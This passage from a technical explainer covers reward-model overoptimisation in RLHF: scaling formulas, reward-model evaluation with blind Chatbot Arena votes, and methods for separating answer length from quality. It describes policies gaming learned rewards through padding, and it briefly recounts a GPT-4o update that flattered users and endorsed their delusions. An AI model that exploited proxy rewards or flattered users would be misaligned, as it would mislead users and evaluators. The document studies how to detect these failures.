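R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The constant α reflects how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β (unrelated to the penalty weight above) reflects how quickly the benefit wears off. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. The second formula does not hold very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

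The first formula peaks at d = α/(2β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. In an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 148 answers. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

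Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their usefulness declined more slowly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. A 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one.

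Their analysis also helps to distinguish a reward that is merely noisy from one that misleads. Suppose that the proxy is the true reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Among answers with a proxy score of c, the average true reward is

c × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy is real, so true reward rises less than predicted but never falls. This matches the middle checkpoint in the first invented table, where raters found an improvement, but a smaller one than the reward indicated. A fall in true reward, as at the late checkpoint, needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues attribute such falls mostly to the policy producing text unlike the reward model's training data.

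The team's example is a reward model that keeps favouring longer answers beyond the lengths in its training data. They say in a footnote that they saw this in other experiments, where policies wrote very long answers when people would prefer a short one. They did not measure length in the experiments behind the curves.

The gold model's scores can depart from human judgment, as one riddle shows. Asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the policy produced "A sponge" among its first ten answers, and the gold model scored it 0.48. From 30,000 answers, the proxy selected one that defined a pothole as a structural vulnerability in a road, and the gold model scored that 0.55. Most people would surely prefer the sponge, which is correct and much shorter. One example cannot establish a general bias, but if the gold model did favour longer answers, the experiment would count padding as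 a real improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

The later paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the reinforcement-learning formula on direct preference optimisation and related methods. The formula fitted win rates against human-written answers, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Adding a length correction to training changed the win rate at a given divergence but did not remove the overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. Smaller models also relied more on simple features such as length. If GPT-4's verdicts are a fair guide to human ones, length was only part of the problem for these methods too.

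### Nine reward models and 12,190 blind votes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the real test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and have people judge the policy, but this takes too long to repeat for every candidate. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes to study which quicker measures predict the result.

The team tested nine reward models using a single starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored all the answers, and its top-scoring answer to each prompt became the "chosen" one. The "rejected" answer came from a randomly drawn rank, which was the same for all nine reward models. The team then used direct preference optimisation to train a separate copy of the starting model on each set of pairs, so the nine trained models differed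 only in which reward model had picked the answers.

For six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared answers from these policies and three untrained baselines. They learned the models' names only after voting. The team collected 12,190 votes, about 2,000 for each model.

The best policy scored 1216 on the site's scale, and the starting model scored 1178. A 400-point gap on that scale means odds of ten to one, so a 38-point lead corresponds to winning about 55% of votes. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the starting model, the lowest at 1172. Their margins of error overlap with the starting model's, so they may not have been worse, but voters detected no improvement from training. Each of the four had learned to imitate the answers that its reward model scored highest.

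The team then compared these results with measures of each reward model that require no training run.

| Measure of the reward model | Correlation with the policy's human score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in predicting individual human votes | Strongest, about 0.8 at best |
| Accuracy in telling correct answers from incorrect ones | Positive but weaker |
| Agreement with people on the ranking of 20 chatbots | Close to zero |
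| Score on RewardBench, an earlier test of reward models | Negative |

Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy on individual votes works best because it is the most fine-grained measure. This fits how the training used the rewards, which was to choose among 16 answers from the same model. A reward model might rank 20 chatbots correctly, because its errors average out over thousands of answers, and still choose badly among those 16. They also found that a reward model's performance on its weakest kinds of prompt predicted the outcome better than its average performance did, perhaps because training can exploit any weak spot.

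With only nine policies, these correlations are very uncertain. The team's headline correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95 by the usual approximation, and the team had tried many combinations of measure and prompt type. The RewardBench result needs particular care because the team had selected reward models that already did well on it, and a narrow range of scores can hide or even reverse a relationship that holds more widely. It is safer to conclude that RewardBench did not separate good reward models from one another than to conclude that a high score is a bad sign.

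The benchmark also includes a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which, judging by its name, favours longer answers. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, it picked the correct one 46% of the time on average, slightly worse than guessing, and 31% of the time on programming problems. So for questions with a checkable answer, longer answers were no more likely to be correct, and in code the longer answer was usually the wrong one.

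The experiment produced one final policy for each reward model, so it can't show votes rising and then falling during training. Frick and colleagues also caution that reinforcement learning, which keeps generating new answers as the policy changes, may lead to more overoptimisation than the method they used.

### Reward, length and votes in the same run

Each of these experiments, together with the earlier one by Singhal and colleagues on length and reward, covers part of the question.

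| Experiment | What varied | Who judged quality | How length came in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Strength of optimisation | People | Limited to 48 tokens |
| Gao and colleagues | Strength of optimisation | A larger reward model | Discussed, not measured |
| Singhal and colleagues | Type of reward | Simulated annotators | Measured before and after training |
| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* | Strength of optimisation | GPT-4 | Training with and without a length correction |
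| Frick and colleagues | Choice of reward model | People, blind | A side analysis adjusted votes for style |

None of the five studies shows reward, answer length and blind human votes together over a single training run in which answers had room to grow. The case against verbosity therefore combines findings from different experiments. Policies trained on a learned reward wrote longer answers, people usually rejected answers that a language model had lengthened, and votes fell in the summarization study when optimisation went too far. These findings suggest that a policy can lose votes by padding its answers, but they don't show at what length that starts, or how much of a fall in votes is due to length rather than to other faults that develop at the same time.

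Votes and reward can also rise together while the model gets worse. Lambert recounts how OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users and endorsed their delusions. It did well in offline tests, and users preferred it in a live comparison. Expert testers had reported that it "felt off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release. The same thing could also happen with padding if the people voting like it.

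## How should a blind comparison be set up, and how many votes does it need?

Papers on training methods often include a small human comparison, and the details vary widely. Three recent examples show which choices matter.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model with a mixed reward. A judge model marked each answer against a checklist for that prompt and gave it an overall score, while a program checked explicit requirements such as word limits. People then compared answers from before and after training. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* compares images from its own training method with those from other methods. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained a small model on medical exam questions, with penalties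 for skipping the reasoning or putting it in the wrong place. They then surveyed people about its answers.

| | Weng and colleagues | *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* | Bin Tarek and Beheshti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 150 | 30 | 10 |
| Raters | Three non-experts | One, an author of the paper | 15 graduates without clinical expertise |
| Order of the answers | Random | Not reported | Trained model apparently always first |
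| Question | Which answer better satisfies the prompt? | Which image has more accurate text? Which looks better? | Which answer follows the format better and reasons more clearly? |
| Ties | "Tie" | "Tie" | "Both" or "Neither" |

### Which checkpoints to compare

Weng and colleagues compared only the starting model and the final one. A majority of raters preferred the final model's answer on 76 prompts and the starting model's on 13, and the other 61 were ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives the final model a win rate of 71%. That is good evidence that training improved the answers overall, but it can't show whether quality peaked earlier in training, as it does in the invented table of three checkpoints.

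An earlier peak is plausible with this reward because the team gradually reduced the weight of the judge's overall score during training, so later stages relied more on the checklist and the program. A checklist can reward a policy for adding items, so padding may raise the reward more late in a run. Weng and colleagues did tell the model that wrote the checklists to prevent high scores through excessive length. Votes on a few intermediate checkpoints would have helped show whether that worked.

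A more informative set would include the starting model, the final model and at least three checkpoints in between. A policy may change faster in some parts of a run than in others, so equal numbers of training steps may not be the best spacing. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, quality varied smoothly with the square root of the KL divergence, so even spacing on that scale is a sensible default. Average answer length is easy to record, and a sudden rise is a good reason to add a checkpoint.

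### Which prompts to use

A policy may do unusually well on prompts it was trained on, so the test needs prompts that were not used in training. Weng and colleagues searched their 12,999 training prompts for overlap with the test prompts and removed 27. They looked for exact copies and for prompts that shared both word sequences and a specific detail, such as a quoted title or a name. Stock phrases alone did not count as a match.

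The prompts should also resemble the ones that users send. Weng and colleagues drew 50 from each of three public test sets, two of which consist of writing tasks. A request for a story leaves more room for a long answer than a question about a cake recipe, so a policy could do well on these prompts and still pad its answers to simple questions. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* used the first 30 prompts in its test set, which is a fair sample only if the set is in no particular order. Drawing prompts at random from real requests avoids both problems, if enough of them can be answered in a sentence or two.

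Each checkpoint should answer each prompt once, with the same sampling settings and length limit. If a team picks the best of several answers for one side, the votes will partly reflect that selection. The length limit should be generous, because raters will mark down an answer for stopping mid-sentence, whatever they think of its length.

### What raters see

People can favour an option because of its position. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none mentioned position as a reason.

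Showing the two answers in random order keeps raters' preference for one side from helping either checkpoint. Suppose that raters who see two equally good answers pick the left one 55% of the time. A checkpoint that always appears on the left would gain five percentage points without being any better. If it appears on the left in half of the comparisons, the effect cancels out.

Bin Tarek and Beheshti call the trained model's answers "Response #1" throughout and do not mention random order, so raters probably always saw those answers first. The trained model won 74 votes to 25, about three to one, although the researchers' text gives a ratio of more than five to one, which does not match their table. Position probably does not explain the whole lead, because it should have helped the trained model on every question, but the vote on three of the ten was within one of an even split. If the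 order was fixed, though, there is no way to tell how much of the lead came from position.

Raters should not see model names, reward scores or other raters' votes. If an answer names the system that wrote it, the team can replace the name with a neutral word. Blinding can also fail without the team noticing, so it helps to ask raters at the end whether they could tell the systems apart and what they thought the study was testing.

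Both answers need the same font and column width, and their formatting must be rendered the same way. If one list appears as bullet points and the other as raw asterisks, the votes will partly reflect how the software displays the answers. Wu cites earlier research in which simple changes of wording or display shifted raters' preferences. For a test of verbosity, both answers should also appear in full. If a box hides everything after the first ten lines, voters who don't scroll won't see how much there is to read.

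### What to ask the raters

Raters should get a neutral question, such as "Which answer would you rather have received?", that lets them decide whether extra detail helps. Weng and colleagues told their raters to consider instruction following, completeness, coherence, factuality, helpfulness and writing quality. Completeness gives raters a reason to prefer the longer answer, and nothing else on the list gives them an equally clear reason to prefer the shorter one. An instruction to be strict about padding would bias raters toward the shorter answer instead.

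The question also shouldn't repeat what the reward measures. Bin Tarek and Beheshti asked which answer better followed the required format, and their reward had penalised departures from that format. The votes are useful evidence that training achieved its immediate aim, but weaker evidence that people would prefer the answers on other grounds.

Without a tie option, raters who have no preference must guess, which adds noise. They may also choose by the most visible difference, which is often length. The three voters in Weng and colleagues' comparison chose a tie on 34% to 47% of pairs. With each tie counted as half a win, all three still produced win rates between 69% and 72%, so how often they chose a tie hardly affected the result.

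Offering "Both" and "Neither" instead of a single "Tie" option provides more information for little extra effort. On one of the ten medical questions, eight of the 15 raters chose "Neither", which suggests that both models had failed. A tie can also be evidence of padding. If a reader has no preference between a 200-word answer and a 400-word answer, the extra 200 words didn't make the longer answer more appealing to that reader. The team should therefore store both lengths with every vote, which any later regression on length will also require.

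A single overall vote does not show why an answer lost. A longer answer may lose because it is padded or because an added paragraph contains a mistake, and separate ratings for correctness, relevance and concision help distinguish the two.

In the image study, *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, the training reward measured only whether an image contained the right text, so images could look worse while the reward rose. The author who rated the images judged text accuracy and visual quality separately, so the ratings could reveal such a trade-off. The rater generally preferred the new method's images for their visual quality but found its text accuracy only competitive with that of the other methods. The protocol did not include an overall choice, so the votes cannot show which quality mattered more.

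In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) had raters watch two clips of a simulated robot driving to the same goal past the same obstacles, pick one, and tick reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The team used 350 of these comparisons to build a reward model. The drawback of this format for a test of padding is that raters gave reasons only in favour of the winner. An answer can win because it is correct and still be twice as long as it should be, so each answer needs its own ratings.

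Raters should make their overall choice before they rate specific qualities. If they have just scored two answers for concision, they will probably give concision more weight than they normally would. But raters who choose first may adjust their ratings to justify the choice. Having different people supply the ratings avoids both problems but requires more reading.

### Who should vote

The 15 people who judged the medical answers had college degrees but no clinical expertise. They could tell whether an answer followed the format, but probably not whether its reasoning was sound, and a persuasive error can mislead even an attentive rater. Weng and colleagues describe their raters as ordinary users, who are better suited to judging everyday writing than specialist answers.

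Raters also need time to read everything. At 240 words a minute, a pair of 400-word answers takes more than three minutes, and 780 such pairs take about 43 hours. Paying by the hour, as Stiennon and colleagues did, removes the incentive to skim. The team can also record how long each vote takes and exclude votes too fast for anyone to have read both answers, as long as it sets the cut-off before looking at the results.

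### Do raters notice when something goes wrong?

Wu tested how well raters keep track of their own choices. He recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and had each of them compare 20 pairs of short chatbot answers. For half of the pairs, he then showed them a single answer labeled as their choice and asked them to explain why it was better. In four of the 20 trials, that answer was the one they had rejected.

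Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases, so they missed it, or at least did not report it, 91% of the time (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%). Of the 50 participants, 39 never objected. The answers were at most 500 characters long, so reading them can't have been much of a burden.

About a fifth of the written explanations drew on the content of the wrong answer. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. Wu then showed this person an answer that called Lucifer himself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. About a third of the explanations matched the answer the participant had chosen, which suggests some memory of it. Another third were too vague to match either.

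The 91% is not an error rate for votes, because the swap came after the vote, when participants could no longer see both answers. Wu notes that professional rating platforms often keep both on screen. Two language models judged whether each explanation showed that the participant had noticed the swap. They counted only explicit statements that the answer was the wrong one, so they may have missed participants who had doubts but did not mention them. Nine people who had not objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, which is a good reason to end any blind comparison with a questionnaire.

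The experiment does show that a team can't count on raters to catch a recording error. Random order makes such errors easier to make, because the software has to match "left" and "right" back to the checkpoints. If it reverses them, every win becomes a loss. Including a few pairs with an obvious winner, such as a pair in which one answer is off topic, will reveal the mistake.

### Repeated pairs

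To measure consistency, the team can show some pairs to the same rater twice, well apart and with the sides reversed. A rater who picks the left side both times has chosen a different answer each time and may be voting by position.

The results also help estimate how many votes are needed. Suppose raters record the opposite of their real preference 10% of the time, at random. They will agree with themselves on about 82% of repeated pairs. If they really prefer the late checkpoint in 40% of comparisons, its observed win rate will be 42%, and detecting the decline will take about 300 votes instead of 200. Real errors are less evenly spread because raters are more likely to change their minds on close pairs. Raters may also repeat a vote because they remember it.

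Careless votes do more damage if the team later trains a reward model on them. In a separate experiment, Wu swapped the labels on some of Anthropic's public preference votes and trained reward models on the result. Swapping 10% at random lowered one model's accuracy on held-out votes by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily miss. Swapping 30% did much more damage when the swaps were on close pairs than when they were on clear ones. With half the labels swapped, the votes contained no information about preference, but the reward model still tended to score longer answers higher (rank correlation 0.39).

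### How many votes?

Suppose first that every vote is independent, with a new prompt and a new rater each time. For a win rate p based on n votes without ties, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Near a win rate of 50%, the margin of error is 18 points with 30 votes, 8 with 150 and 7 with 190. Halving the margin requires four times as many votes. With one vote on each of 30 prompts, as in the image study, a 60% win rate would be well within the margin of an even split.

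Ties narrow the margin of error, because a tie counts as half a point, which is closer to the average than a win or a loss is. For the 71% win rate that Weng and colleagues found, the margin is about 5 points if each prompt counts once, scored by majority verdict. The team cautions that it did not design the check to have statistical power. The check was still easily large enough to detect the difference between the starting and final models, but it would have been too small to reliably detect a late decline of a few points.

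A margin of 7 points doesn't mean that a test will reliably detect a 7-point deficit. If the true win rate is 43%, a sample of 190 votes will show a statistically clear decline only about half the time. Researchers usually plan for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size. To tell a true win rate p from 50% with that power, they need about

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

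votes.

| True win rate | Independent votes needed |
|---|---|
| 35% | 85 |
| 40% | 200 |
| 45% | 780 |
| 48% | 4,900 |

A team can save many votes by comparing a late checkpoint directly with the best earlier one. In the invented example, the middle checkpoint won 74% of votes against the starting model and the late one won 61%. Detecting that gap with 80% power would take about 200 votes on each checkpoint, or 400 in all. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the same figures imply that the late checkpoint would win only 35% of direct comparisons with the middle one, a difference that takes about 85 votes to detect.

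The direct comparison needs fresh votes because the highest win rate is probably partly due to luck. If five checkpoints are equally good and each receives 150 votes, the highest observed win rate will be nearly 5 points too high on average. A team that reused those votes could mistake a chance drop from that peak for overoptimisation.

### When votes are not independent

Two people who judge the same pair tend to agree, so a second vote on that pair adds less information than a vote on a new one. If m raters judge each of k pairs, and the correlation between their votes is ρ, the votes are worth about

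k × m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Weng and colleagues collected 450 votes, from three raters on each of 150 pairs. They do not report the correlation, but if it was 0.5, those votes were worth about 225 independent ones. Adding more raters would soon stop helping, because with that correlation even an unlimited number could not make 150 pairs worth more than 300 votes. One vote on each of 450 pairs would usually be better value, with several raters on a small subset to measure agreement.

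The medical survey shows how much this can matter. Bin Tarek and Beheshti had 150 votes but only ten questions. If "Both" and "Neither" count as ties, the trained model's win rate was 66%. Treating all 150 votes as independent gives a margin of error of about 6 points. Because the trained model did much better on some questions than on others, treating the ten questions as the sample raises the margin to about 10 points, which still leaves the trained model clearly ahead. The researchers also report a chi-square statistic of 13.36, which measures how far the votes depart from an even split between the four options, but the counts in their table give about 52. Both figures assume that the votes are independent.

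Votes from the same rater are correlated too, because some people like long answers more than others do. Even a weak correlation matters if each person votes many times. Suppose the correlation between one rater's votes on different pairs is only 0.02. If three people cast 260 votes each, their 780 votes are worth about 126 independent ones as evidence of what people in general prefer. The same number of votes from 78 people casting ten each would be worth about 660. With a single rater, as in the image study, it is impossible to separate one person's taste from a preference that others share.

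A team with a starting model, four later checkpoints and 1,000 votes could use 600 votes to compare each later checkpoint with the starting model on 150 prompts, with one vote per prompt. This gives each comparison a margin of error of about 8 points. Another 200 fresh votes could compare the final checkpoint directly with the best earlier one, and the remaining 200 could go to repeated pairs and second opinions. With 40 raters, each would cast 25 votes.

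If the final checkpoint won 47% of the 200 direct comparisons, the 7-point margin would give a range of 40% to 54%. That range includes both a slight improvement and a serious decline, so the team would need more votes before concluding that the later training had done no harm.

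## How can the effect of length be separated from the effect of content?

A late checkpoint may lose a blind comparison because its answers grew longer or because they got worse, and the team can't tell which from the win rate alone. If the team stored the length of both answers with every vote, it can estimate how the vote would have gone at equal length by comparing only answers of similar length, sorting the votes by the gap in length, or adding the gap as a variable in the Bradley-Terry model.

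A hypothetical comparison illustrates all of these. A late checkpoint, whose answers average 400 words, wins 55% of 600 votes against a middle checkpoint, whose answers average 240 words. There are no ties.

### Comparing answers of similar length

The simplest method is to keep only the pairs whose answers are about equally long. Suppose this leaves 100 of the 600 votes, and the late checkpoint wins 45% of them. Length can explain little of that result, but the margin of error is now 10 points. The remaining pairs are also unrepresentative, because they come from the prompts on which training added few words.

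A team can avoid discarding votes by producing answers of similar length to compare. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), Hu, Song and colleagues did this for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares each answer with a reference answer by GPT-4. They had GPT-4 write references in five length bands, from 0–200 words to 800–1,000 words. The judge then compared each tested answer with the reference from the same band.

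They used these references to measure how much of the gain from direct preference optimisation (DPO) came from length. DPO lengthened answers from roughly 200 words to roughly 280 in three sizes of TÜLU 2, an open model. The largest model's win rate rose by 8.3 points against the usual reference and by 7.0 points against the matched ones.

That comparison understates the effect of length because the win rates were low, and a percentage point corresponds to a larger difference in Bradley-Terry scores near zero than near 50%. The logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), corrects for this because it is the inverse of σ and converts a win rate back into a score difference. On that scale, about two thirds of the largest model's gain and about half of the smallest model's remained at matched length.

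The length bands are wide, so a 210-word answer can still be compared with a 390-word reference. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that fitting a reference to a word count may change its quality.

### Sorting the votes by length gap

Sorting keeps every vote. The team groups the pairs by their gap in length and calculates a win rate for each group, much as Singhal and colleagues did with rewards. A convenient measure of the gap is

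gap = (L_A − L_B) / (L_A + L_B),

where L_A and L_B are the two lengths. The gap is 0 when the answers are equally long and 1/3 when A is twice as long as B. The 600 invented votes might divide like this:

| Late answer compared with the middle one | Average gap | Votes | Late checkpoint's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the same length | 0 | 100 | 45% |
| About 1.4 times as long | 0.18 | 200 | 52% |
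| About 2.2 times as long | 0.38 | 300 | 60% |

The late checkpoint did best in pairs where its answer was much longer, and its overall 55% reflects the large number of such pairs. Sorting the pairs by difference in length would also reveal any turning point, for instance if voters liked moderately longer answers but rejected the longest.

A small group can distort this method's result. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tested a "length-balanced" win rate, which gives equal weight to the pairs in which the tested model wrote more and those in which it wrote less. They tried to cheat by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where the full answer was much better than the reference and about as long. This raised the balanced win rate by 40.8 points, probably because a few excellent answers made up the longer group and so counted for half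 the score.

### Adding length to the Bradley-Terry model

Regression uses all the votes at once. The model becomes

P(A beats B) = σ(quality gap + g × length gap),

where g is the effect of length on the logit scale. The team calculates the length gap for each pair, then fits the quality gap and g to the votes. Finally, it sets the length gap to zero. What remains, σ(quality gap), is the length-adjusted win rate. Stiennon and colleagues made a length adjustment of this general kind to their summary votes in 2020.

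For the invented votes, the fit gives a g of about 1.6. The average length gap is 0.25, so length contributed 1.6 × 0.25 = +0.40 on the logit scale. The raw win rate of 55% is +0.20 on that scale. Subtracting 0.40 leaves −0.20, which converts to an adjusted win rate of 45%. Using averages is a close approximation when win rates are near 50%. If the extra words are padding, the later checkpoint won its majority through padding, and at equal length people would have leaned towards the earlier one.

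The adjusted rate is less precise than the raw rate, with a margin of about 8 points instead of 4, because so few pairs were close to equal length. It could be anywhere from 37% to 53%, which is too wide a range to tell whether the content got worse. The evidence that length won votes is stronger, since the range for g is about 0.5 to 2.7. Halving the margin on the adjusted rate would take about 2,400 votes.

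Now suppose another late checkpoint has the same average length gap but wins only 42% of its votes, and the fit gives a g of −1.44. Length contributed −1.44 × 0.25 = −0.36. The raw rate is −0.32 on the logit scale, so removing this contribution leaves +0.04, an adjusted rate of 51%. Padding lost the checkpoint votes, and its content appears to be no worse. The team would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both checkpoints from the raw rates alone.

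The formula assumes that each increase in the gap has the same effect. If preference rises with length and then falls, as in the earlier worked example, which peaks at 300 words, the rise and fall can offset each other in a straight-line fit and give a g near zero. Looking at the sorted table before trusting the fit can reveal this pattern.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

The largest public use of this method is on the website that *Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced, where Frick and colleagues collected their blind votes. The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena. According to its *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings.

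*Does style matter?* (August 2024), from LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, added four features to its Bradley-Terry model: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, like the length gap above, and is then normalised so that the coefficients are comparable.

| Features in the model | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
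|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the normalisation is the usual one, a coefficient gives the effect of a difference of one standard deviation. An answer one standard deviation longer would then win about 56% of votes between two otherwise equal models. That equals about 43 points on the site's scale, more than the 38 points gained by training with the best reward model in the experiment by Frick and colleagues.

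The coefficient for lists drops from 0.111 to 0.031 when the model includes length. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so omitting length attributes part of length's effect to lists. The coefficient for length has the same problem whenever the model omits something that tends to come with length.

The adjustment changed the rankings a good deal:

| Model | Unadjusted rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
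|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The length-only column matters most for a question about verbosity. Claude 3 Opus gained only two places when scores were adjusted for length alone, and most of its rise came from the adjustment for formatting. Ranks also exaggerate small changes when many models have similar scores, so Arena now publishes a range of plausible ranks beside each model's position.

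The site still uses the method, now on a much larger scale. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard listed 427 models and 9.24 million votes (Arena, 2026). LMArena has released the ranking code, including the extension for style features, so a developer can run the same analysis on private votes. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and emotional tone to the style features.

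According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site stopped adjusting its search leaderboard for style by default in August 2025, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. A developer should therefore estimate g from the votes in their own test rather than reuse 0.249. The changelog also records that in May 2026 Arena added terms for two biases in votes from a new kind of session, one towards the left-hand answer and one towards models from the same company as the earlier replies. The same regression can adjust for any bias that a team can record for each vote.

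### Length control for a judge model

AlpacaEval uses a judge model where Arena uses people. A version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a baseline model, and gives the probability that it prefers each one. Dubois and colleagues fitted these probabilities with

σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ × tanh(ΔL/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x).

The two θ terms are the general quality of the tested model m and the baseline b. ΔL is the difference in length, and s is its standard deviation. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference has little more effect than a large one. The last term accounts for the difficulty of prompt x, γ_x, which may affect the two models differently. Dropping the length term and averaging over the prompts gives the length-controlled win rate. Each tested model has its own length coefficient, φ, whereas Arena fits one for all models.

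The correction made the benchmark much harder to game. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. With length control, the range narrowed to 41.9% to 51.6%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. A Mistral-based model from Snorkel, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and dropped eight places.

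Controlling for length raised the rank correlation between the judge and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the difference could still be due to chance (p = 0.07). Arena's rankings were not yet adjusted for style, so they could include any preference human voters had for longer answers. The increase therefore suggests that the judge had been giving length more weight than people did.

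Regression can also fail when bad answers differ in length from good ones. In the truncation trick described above, the shortened answers lose because they are useless, but a plain regression attributes the losses to length and compensates for them, raising the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues added a weak penalty on φ, which lowered the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still above the original 3.7%.

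Hu and colleagues also had people vote, which provides a check on the regression. They gave GPT-4 three different instructions and compared its answers with the usual reference and with references of matched length.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | People, usual reference | People, matched reference | Length-controlled AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 29.6% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% | 54.1% |
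| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% | 49.4% |

They compare the last column with the first column of votes and conclude that length control departs badly from human preference. But length control estimates a preference at equal length, so the matched votes are the fairer comparison. Against those votes, it is off by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points. The last error is serious because people still preferred the detailed, relevant and logical answers at matched length, while the regression put them level with the baseline. The matched references may have been weaker texts, which would explain part of the gap. The regression may also have removed the effect of some real quality along with the effect of length.

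### When the extra length is the improvement

That possibility is the main objection to adjusting for length. Adding useful content often makes an answer longer. Suppose training taught a policy only to add a warning where the reader needs one, like the note about oven time in the cake example. The new answers win where they contain a warning and split the votes evenly elsewhere. In a regression on these votes, longer answers win and answers of equal length tie, so the adjusted win rate is 50%. The result would be the same if the policy had instead added padding that voters happened to like.

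Statisticians call length a mediator here because training affects length, which then affects the vote. Adjusting for a mediator removes every effect that passes through it, useful or not. LMSYS acknowledges this, noting that a worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

Hu and colleagues argue that length affects a judge mainly through the information it carries. In one of their tests, GPT-4 answers repeated three times lost to the single copies more often than they won. Answers with more information won more often. A model judged these comparisons, so the results don't establish how people would vote, but they make it hard to treat a length coefficient as a pure measure of padding.

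The raw win rate therefore remains the measure of which response people prefer to receive. The adjusted rate helps explain that preference, but it describes 240-word answers that the late checkpoint never wrote and nobody has read.

Rewriting the answers, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, separates padding from useful detail more directly. If an editor cuts only the repetition and stock phrases from a sample of the late checkpoint's answers, and blind raters prefer the cut versions, that is much better evidence that the padding made the answers worse than any coefficient estimated from answers whose lengths vary naturally.

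### When hard prompts get the longest answers

Prompt difficulty can also bias the regression. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger et al., 2026) cites earlier findings that models write more when they are uncertain and that their verbose answers are often less accurate. If a policy writes most on the prompts it handles worst, its long answers will lose because they are wrong, and g will be negative even if no reader minds the length.

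The figures from the second invented case could arise in this way. Suppose half the prompts are easy, and on these the late checkpoint's answers are as long as the middle checkpoint's and win 51% of votes. On the hard half, its answers are three times as long, contain more mistakes, and win 33%. The raw rate is 42% and the average length gap is 0.25, as before. A regression on length alone again gives an adjusted rate of 51%, so the team would wrongly conclude that the content was no worse.

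To keep prompt difficulty from distorting the estimated effect of length, a team can compare answers to prompts of similar difficulty. AlpacaEval can fit a difficulty for every prompt because more than 120 models have answered each one. A team with only one vote per prompt can instead sort prompts into a few types before the vote and estimate a separate quality gap for each type. If longer answers to hard prompts do no worse than shorter ones, length probably did not cause the lost votes. If every answer to a hard prompt is long, no regression can separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, and the team has to check the answers for errors.

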